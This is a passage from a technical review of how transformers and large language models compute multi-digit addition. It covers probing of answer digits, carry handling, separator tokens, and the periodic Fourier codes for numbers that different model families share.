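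### Working out only the next token

Baeumel and colleagues also predict which digits of the answer a model's vector contains at the equals sign. Their minimal computation hypothesis is that a model works out what its next token requires and is under no direct pressure to work out more. In 347 + 231, a model that writes the units first only has to produce an 8 at the equals sign, so its vector there should not contain the 7 or the 5. The vector of a model that writes 578 as one token should contain all three digits.

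To test this, the researchers trained linear probes on the vectors at the equals sign. In models that write digits, the probes could recover the units digit from the final layer. They got the tens digit right only 11% of the time for models that read digits and 12% for models that read whole numbers, compared with 10% for guessing. In models that write whole numbers, all three digits were recoverable by the last layer, though the linear probes were less accurate on the units digit in models that also read whole numbers, which often get that digit wrong themselves.

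The result for models that write the whole answer as one token is nearly inevitable, because a final vector that leads the model to write 578 must distinguish it from 577 and 568, and so contains all three digits in some form. The absence of later digits in the other models is more informative, because training could have put them there.

It could have done so because training adjusts what a model computes at one position partly to improve its outputs at later positions, which receive the result through attention. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching. It tested a two-layer model that sometimes had to output a sum of ten sine values, each calculated from a different earlier number. The model learned to calculate each sine at that number's own position, before it was useful, even when only one output in a hundred required the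 sum. When Wu and colleagues blocked the training signal from later positions, the model did only slightly better than one that always answers zero.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) describes another way a model can come to run a calculation at a position where it doesn't help. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learns because it helps at one position may also run at others.

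Baeumel and colleagues therefore overstate when they write that there is no training reward for knowing later digits, because the loss on the tens digit can also affect what the model computes at the equals sign. Their models apparently didn't need to prepare later digits there, since they can retrieve the digits they need and add them in the next forward pass. Preparing a digit in advance might help on a harder task or in a model with fewer layers.

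### When the leading digit comes first

Baeumel and colleagues also trained models to write numbers in the ordinary order, where the first digit may depend on a carry from columns the model hasn't written yet, and probed them at the same position. The second digit of the answer is the tens digit in both orders, but the third is the units digit in the ordinary order and the hundreds digit when the units come first.

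| Operands (answer in digits) | Second digit, units first | Second digit, leading digit first | Third digit, units first | Third digit, leading digit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| Whole numbers | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

The second digit becomes more readable because the carry and the digit come from the same addition. To output 4 as the first digit of 147 + 255, the model must compute whether the tens column reaches ten. That column adds up to 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. The first digit of 10 is the carry to the hundreds column, and the last is the tens digit of the answer. A model that computes the total to get the carry also computes the next digit, although the loss at this position depends only on the 4.

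Baeumel and colleagues connect this to what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs, information that a model computes because it helps with the current token and that is also useful later. The need for a carry best explains the rise. Pre-caching and shared weights could also make later digits readable, but both were possible when the units came first, and the tens digit stayed unreadable then.

The model only needs to compute whether the column's total reaches ten, not the exact total. From a vector containing only this fact, a probe could get the digit right about 19% of the time. The 29% accuracy for models that read digits is not far above this, so their vectors may contain little more than the carry and a rough estimate of the total. The 69% accuracy for models that read whole numbers is far too high for that, so these models must have computed much of the tens digit itself.

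Both kinds of model output digits, so this difference comes from the input format. The contents of the vectors therefore don't depend on the output format alone. A model that takes whole numbers as input may have to retrieve each operand as one piece, which would bring all three columns to the equals sign together, while a model that takes digits could retrieve only the ones it needs.

Poor probe accuracy on a digit doesn't show that a model ignores that position. In models that read and write digits, probes read the answer's third digit, the units, with only 13% accuracy, which Baeumel and colleagues compare to the one-digit lookahead of large models. But the probed models got all 500 test sums right. If they had ignored the units when writing the hundreds digit, and made the best guess whenever the tens digits summed to nine, they would have got roughly 20 wrong. So they did use the carry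 from the units. The same may be true of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, where probes also read the units poorly.

### Exact carrying in longer numbers

The leading digit depends on the units in about one in ten three-digit sums, which is evidently often enough for a small model to learn the rule. Long chains are much rarer, so Quirke and colleagues added them to their training data. They generated 40% of the problems at random and changed the rest to include more hard cases, mainly by altering digits of one operand so that more columns summed to nine. Their model for 13-digit sums, with two layers and three attention heads per layer, made one error in a million problems, so the transformer architecture doesn't limit models to the short lookahead of Mistral 7B and similar models. Fine-tuning on long chains also extended the lookahead of Gemma 2 2B, but only up to the length it was trained on.

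Even with the right data, a one-layer model got 12,621 of a million five-digit sums wrong, while two-layer models got none wrong. Extra long chains made one-layer models learn faster but not better, and more attention heads didn't help. Replacing the equals sign with the word "equals", to give the model more steps before it had to answer, didn't help either. This makes sense because attention in a one-layer model can read only the original token vectors, so no other position can use what the model computes at an extra position. With a second layer, the model can classify each column first and then combine the results.

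### A blank before each digit

Extra positions can make a large difference in deeper models. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer models to multiply two four-digit numbers and write the answer directly, with the leading digit first. In one version, a blank token separated neighbouring digits in both the operands and the answer. The three runs with blanks got 89%, 80% and 78% of the answers right, and the only run without blanks got 1%. Carries are much harder in this task than in adding two numbers, because they can be as large as 30.

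The model predicts each answer digit from the vector at the blank before it. In the middle layers, these vectors form a ring, with position corresponding to the size of the incoming carry. By the last layer, they group by the digit the model is about to write. To test whether the model uses the carry at the blank, Satariyan and colleagues patched the blank before the thousands digit with a vector from another problem. The two problems had different carries but, in nearly all cases, the same column sum. Patching after the fifth layer changed the digit to match the new carry in 84% of cases. Patches at any other position had almost no effect. Because the column sums nearly always matched, these results don't show whether the blank holds the carry itself or the column's total with the carry already added.

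The carry into the next column to the left, the ten-thousands, first appears at the blank before the hundred-thousands digit, and only later at the blank before the ten-thousands digit, where the model adds it. The model writes the hundred-thousands digit first, which requires knowing the carry into the ten-thousands column. It apparently works out that carry for the hundred-thousands digit and then passes it on to the next step, so here information from one step does help with the next.

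Satariyan and colleagues suggest that blanks help because, without them, the vector at each digit must both represent that digit and predict the next one. The blanks also double the number of positions at which the model can compute, and they may make it easier to line up columns. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and the compact format was run only once, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. But each digit is a separate token in both versions, so how hard a task is to learn must depend on more than how much of the answer each token contains.

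### From small models to large ones

These experiments can show what a transformer can learn, but not what a large language model has learned. Training a model only on addition, with each pair of numbers appearing dozens of times, strongly favours an exact method. General text contains sums only occasionally, and a model trained on it uses the same weights to learn many other things. Quirke and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim their mechanism carries over to large models.

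The effects of input and output tokens are also hard to separate in large models, which use one tokenizer for both. The separate digit circuits in Llama 3 and OLMo 2 fit the idea that the output format shapes a model's internals, but those models also read three digits at a time. Baeumel and colleagues padded every number to three digits, so their whole-number tokens always lined up and they could not observe the misaligned chunks that make longer sums hard for Llama 3. Regrouping the digits of the operands nearly doubled the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on ten-digit problems, so input tokens may well matter more in large models than in these small ones.

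Larger models may also prepare more in advance. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in small language models such as GPT-2, but more in larger ones, including a model with 2.8 billion parameters. If the trend continues, a large model could work out later digits before it needs them, even if a small one doesn't. However, Rofin and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, internal features that mainly affected later tokens were less useful for predicting upcoming tokens than features that mainly affected the next one. That result comes from general text, where a later word seldom depends on an exact calculation, so it is weak evidence about how the same model would handle a carry.

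## Number codes shared across model families

Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 come from different developers, but their embedding vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 have much the same structure, including patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. Mistral 7B, which processes numbers one digit at a time, builds a similar code for a number's digits in its early layers. These codes represent a number's digits, but they don't determine how a model adds, and the repeating patterns don't include the carry.

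### Patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers

The vector that a model looks up for a token is the token's embedding. Suppose the embedding of the number $n$ contains the two values

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

These codes represent a number as a point that moves once around a circle every $T$ numbers, as in the code that Feucht and colleagues found for sums in Llama 3.1 8B. A period of $T = 10$ gives the last digit, and a period of $T = 2$ shows whether the number is odd or even. Periods 2 and 5 together also determine the last digit. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7.

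Researchers find such patterns with a Fourier transform, which splits the variation in the embeddings across the numbers 0 to 999 into waves and measures the strength of each. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the embeddings of many language models.

They also found such waves in the outputs of GPT-2 XL, an older model they had fine-tuned on sums. When it added 15 and 93, one layer gave more weight to all even numbers, while most gave more weight to numbers close to the answer, 108. As in Llama 3.1, the long waves gave the answer's approximate size and the short ones the exact number.

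### Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 compared

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, tested whether the same pairs of numbers have similar embeddings in different models. For each of eight models, they calculated how similar the embeddings of every two numbers are, such as 12 and 13 or 12 and 500, and then compared the results across models. They used similarities because each model arranges its vectors in its own way, so the embeddings themselves can't be compared coordinate by coordinate.

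For every pair of models, within and across families, the codes for numbers were more alike than the codes for 1,000 random tokens that all the models shared. The Phi models matched the others less well.

In a second comparison, the researchers ranked the waves in each model's number embeddings by strength. The 63 strongest were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, so the perfect agreement isn't a separate finding. But 1,000 numbers allow about 500 frequencies, and the same 63 would not be strongest in all eight models by chance. Some of these waves may be unrelated to digits, since a code that simply grows with the number also shows up in a Fourier transform, mostly as slow waves.

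The comparison left out models with more than 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, which excluded a known exception, OLMo 2 32B. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, found little of the wave pattern in this model's embeddings, and a probe designed for such waves read them poorly. Yet the model got 0.05% of sums of two numbers below 500 wrong, compared with 0.24% for Llama 3 8B and 1.12% for OLMo 2 7B. A model can therefore add accurately without this pattern in its embeddings, though the pattern may still appear in later layers of OLMo 2 32B.

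There is some evidence that the pattern helps a smaller model. In the one-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted only the embeddings of these numbers to fit the pattern, the model's error rate on additions involving the four numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

These comparisons work only for models that have a single token for every number from 0 to 999. Mistral, Gemma and Qwen have number embeddings for only the ten digits, so a pattern with a period of 10 would fit just once, leaving no repetition to find. The newer Qwen 3.5 still splits numbers into single digits, according to *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026), and so does Gemma 4, according to *A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026).

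### The same digit code in Mistral 7B

A model with single-digit tokens can still form a code for a multi-digit number after its first few layers, once attention has brought the digits together. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva looked for such a code in Mistral 7B and compared the model with Llama 3 8B. They gave both models the numbers from 1 to 2000 and took the vector at each number's last token.

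They trained a circular probe for each decimal place on 1,800 of the numbers and tested it on the other 200. Each probe projects the vector onto two directions to get a point on a circle, and the angle of that point gives the digit. The probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over the layers from layer 3 on, and they made no errors in Mistral's best layer.

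Levy and Geva also tried other bases, where accuracy was usually below 20%. Part of the gap with base 10 arises because a single misread digit counts as a failure, and a number close to 2000 has 11 digits in base 2. The comparison with bases 9 and 11 is fair, because numbers in this range have at most four digits in those bases, as in base 10. A probe that had to place all 2,000 numbers on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

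To test whether the model uses this code, researchers changed one digit at a time in Llama 3 8B. Each prompt was a number plus zero, such as "375 + 0 =". For example, moving the point for the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle in layer 3 turns the 7 into a 2, so the model should answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for each of the other two. About half of the answers were exact or close.

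Replacing the number with a random one would give the intended answer only 0.1% of the time, so the code does affect the output. However, the researchers had to amplify the changed part of the vector by a factor of 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. The model probably has other information about the number that competes with this code.

Levy and Geva didn't run this test on Mistral. It would probably work less well there, because the patching experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that Mistral takes only the units digit from an operand's last token when it adds.

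Gemma 2 2B, another model with single-digit tokens, has a circular code for the answer. When it solves three-digit sums, its internal vectors separate by the hundreds digit of the answer and form a rough circle by layer 25, according to *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025).

### A visible period and a readable remainder

An embedding can have a strong wave with period 10 even if the model can't read the last digit from it. Fu and colleagues found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including several that aren't transformers, and in older word vectors. Even a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text has these waves, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Such a count doesn't help to tell whether a number is odd or even.

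As a stricter test, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the remainder when a number is divided by 2, 5 or 10. They probed several small networks that they had trained on the same ten billion tokens of text, using Llama 3's tokenizer. These included a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and passes a summary forward instead of using attention. The probes' scores run from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

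| Source of the number code | Remainder after division by 2 | Remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| LSTM | about 0 | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| Frequency of each number in the text | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM had a stronger period-10 wave than the transformer, but the probe couldn't recover the last digit from it. The table slightly exaggerates the contrast because the transformer was trained with Muon, a newer optimizer (a method for adjusting the weights during training), while the LSTM was trained with AdamW. With AdamW, the transformer still scored 72 for division by 10, far above the LSTM.

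Adding residual connections to the LSTM closed much of the gap, so attention isn't the whole explanation either. These connections let each layer add to a vector instead of replacing it.

Fu and colleagues also prove that a wave can be arbitrarily strong while a linear probe barely beats guessing. The strength of a wave depends only on group averages, such as the average embedding of all even numbers and that of all odd numbers, but a probe has to put each number in the right group. If the numbers within a group vary a lot in the direction that separates the averages, the groups overlap even when their averages are far apart.

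Here is a small example based on their construction, in which each embedding is a single value:

| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 0 | 10 | 0.01 | 10.01 | 0.02 | 10.02 |
| Code B | 0 | 10 | 11 | 21 | 22 | 32 |

In both codes, odd numbers are on average 10 higher than even ones, so the period-2 wave is equally strong. In code A, a cut-off at 7 separates the even numbers from the odd ones all the way up to 999. In code B, the steps alternate between 10 and 1, which makes the period easy to see. But even and odd numbers also alternate along the line, so no cut-off classifies more than 501 of the 1,000 numbers correctly.

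(The theorem also says that if the wave has no strength at all, no linear probe can beat guessing. As worded, this is too strong. If the numbers 0 to 5 have the codes −1, 1, −1, 1, 2, −2, the even and odd averages are both zero, yet a cut-off at zero gets four of the six right. The statement does hold for logistic regression fitted to all the numbers, and the paper's linear probes use logistic regression.)

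The text around the numbers makes remainders readable. When the researchers swapped numbers between documents, which cut their connection to the surrounding words, the transformer's score for division by 10 fell from 85 to 29. When they drew every number at random according to its overall frequency, the score fell to zero. The waves remained in both cases.

This suggests that different families may end up with similar codes because their developers train them on similar kinds of text. Eight released models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V3, all scored at least 98 for division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, only DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest, scored well above zero, at 84.

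### Training on sums in one token or two

Models can also learn readable remainders from addition alone, but apparently only if the numbers are split across tokens. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on sums and no other text:

| Numbers in the sums | Tokens per number | Optimizer | Remainders for 2, 5 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to nine digits | Up to three | Muon or AdamW | Readable |
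| Up to three digits | One | Muon or AdamW | Not readable |
| Six digits | Two | Not specified | Readable |
| Six digits | Mostly one | Not specified | Not readable |

The first two rows differ in both the length of the numbers and how many tokens they take up. In the last two rows, both models learned six-digit addition and only the tokenizer differed. One tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, as Llama 3's does, and the other had a single token for most numbers.

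The paper doesn't name the optimizer for the six-digit comparison, but the result probably doesn't depend on it. With nine-digit numbers, Muon and AdamW led to almost the same waves and nearly perfect scores. With three-digit numbers, neither produced readable remainders. The optimizer and the random starting weights did affect which waves appeared in these single-token models.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the last token of the answer, which is the sum of the low chunks modulo 1000. The model must produce the same last token whether the low chunks sum to 16 or 1016, which suits a circular code. Their models also use the same vectors to read and write tokens, so this requirement on the output directly shapes the embeddings.

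If every number and answer is one token, the sums never wrap around, so periods that divide 1000 have no particular advantage.

This explains why a circular code is useful, but not why it has periods of 2, 5 and 10. A single circle with a period of 1000 gives each of the 1,000 remainders its own position and contains no waves with shorter periods. This contradicts the paper's claim that a model that tells all the remainders apart must have some wave strength at every period that divides 1000. In practice, though, neighbouring numbers on this circle are easily confused because they are only 0.36 degrees apart.

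An experiment with other bases also shows that having digits that wrap around isn't enough for a model to learn readable remainders. A model trained on sums in base 15 learned readable remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, but one trained in base 16 learned none, although base-16 digits wrap around too. The researchers attribute the difference to prime factors. Both 10 and 15 are products of two different primes, so two small remainders together identify a digit. That is impossible for 16, whose only prime factor is 2.

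Token frequency could also explain the result of the six-digit comparison. A tokenizer with one token for every number up to 999,999 has a thousand times as many number tokens as Llama 3's, so each appears much less often in training. That alone could keep the model from learning a regular code.

Even so, an earlier experiment fits the idea that single-token sums don't teach the decimal code. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model with GPT-2 XL's architecture from scratch on sums of single-token numbers, they found no sign of the short waves, and accuracy was lower than in the pretrained model. A network with random starting weights reached perfect accuracy once they gave it a pretrained model's embeddings. The decimal code evidently helps with these sums, even if training on them alone doesn't produce it.

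### One code, different ways to add

The periodic code can't determine the carry between two tokens. For example, 16 (8 + 8) and 1016 (382 + 634) have the same remainder modulo 1000, so they occupy the same point on every circle whose period divides 1000, but only the second sum produces a carry into the next token. The model needs other information to distinguish them, such as the approximate size of the sum. Two model families could therefore share all their short periods and still compute the carry differently.

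Networks can also use the same circular embeddings for different calculations when there is no carry. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two algorithms that small networks learn for addition on a circle, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 5 + 9 = 2. The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, 150 and 270 degrees, to get 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. This requires the network to multiply parts of the two embeddings.

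The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 5 and 9 o'clock lies inside the circle, in the direction of 7 o'clock. Doubling 7 gives 14, which is again 2 o'clock. A midpoint in the direction of 1 o'clock would also mean 2, so the network has to recognise a pair of opposite slices. This is easier for ordinary neurons because it requires absolute values rather than multiplication.

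*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) replies that both types of network use the same abstract algorithm, which combines several approximate remainders. Whether two models share a computation therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. Patching the carry in a particular model requires the detailed description.

Researchers sometimes infer how a model adds from how it encodes numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) found that three language models represent a sum as a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size. The paper concludes that all three use the Clock algorithm, but it traced the individual components only in GPT-J, an older model. The evidence for the other two is weaker because a different calculation could produce the same helix for the answer.

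A model may not need a circular code for the answer either. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models using four formats, and in one of them, circular probes couldn't recover the answer's digits even though the models added well.

Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B are the clearest case of models that share a number code but handle the carry differently. In Mistral 7B, a few attention heads move the carry over from the next column, while Llama 3 8B can compute the carries of a three-digit sum in its MLP layers.

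Results are similar for comparing numbers. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) found a consistent circuit in four Qwen models, built around one or two attention heads. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the signal appeared earlier and was spread over many components. Gemma 2 and Qwen both tokenize numbers digit by digit, so tokenization can't explain the difference between them.
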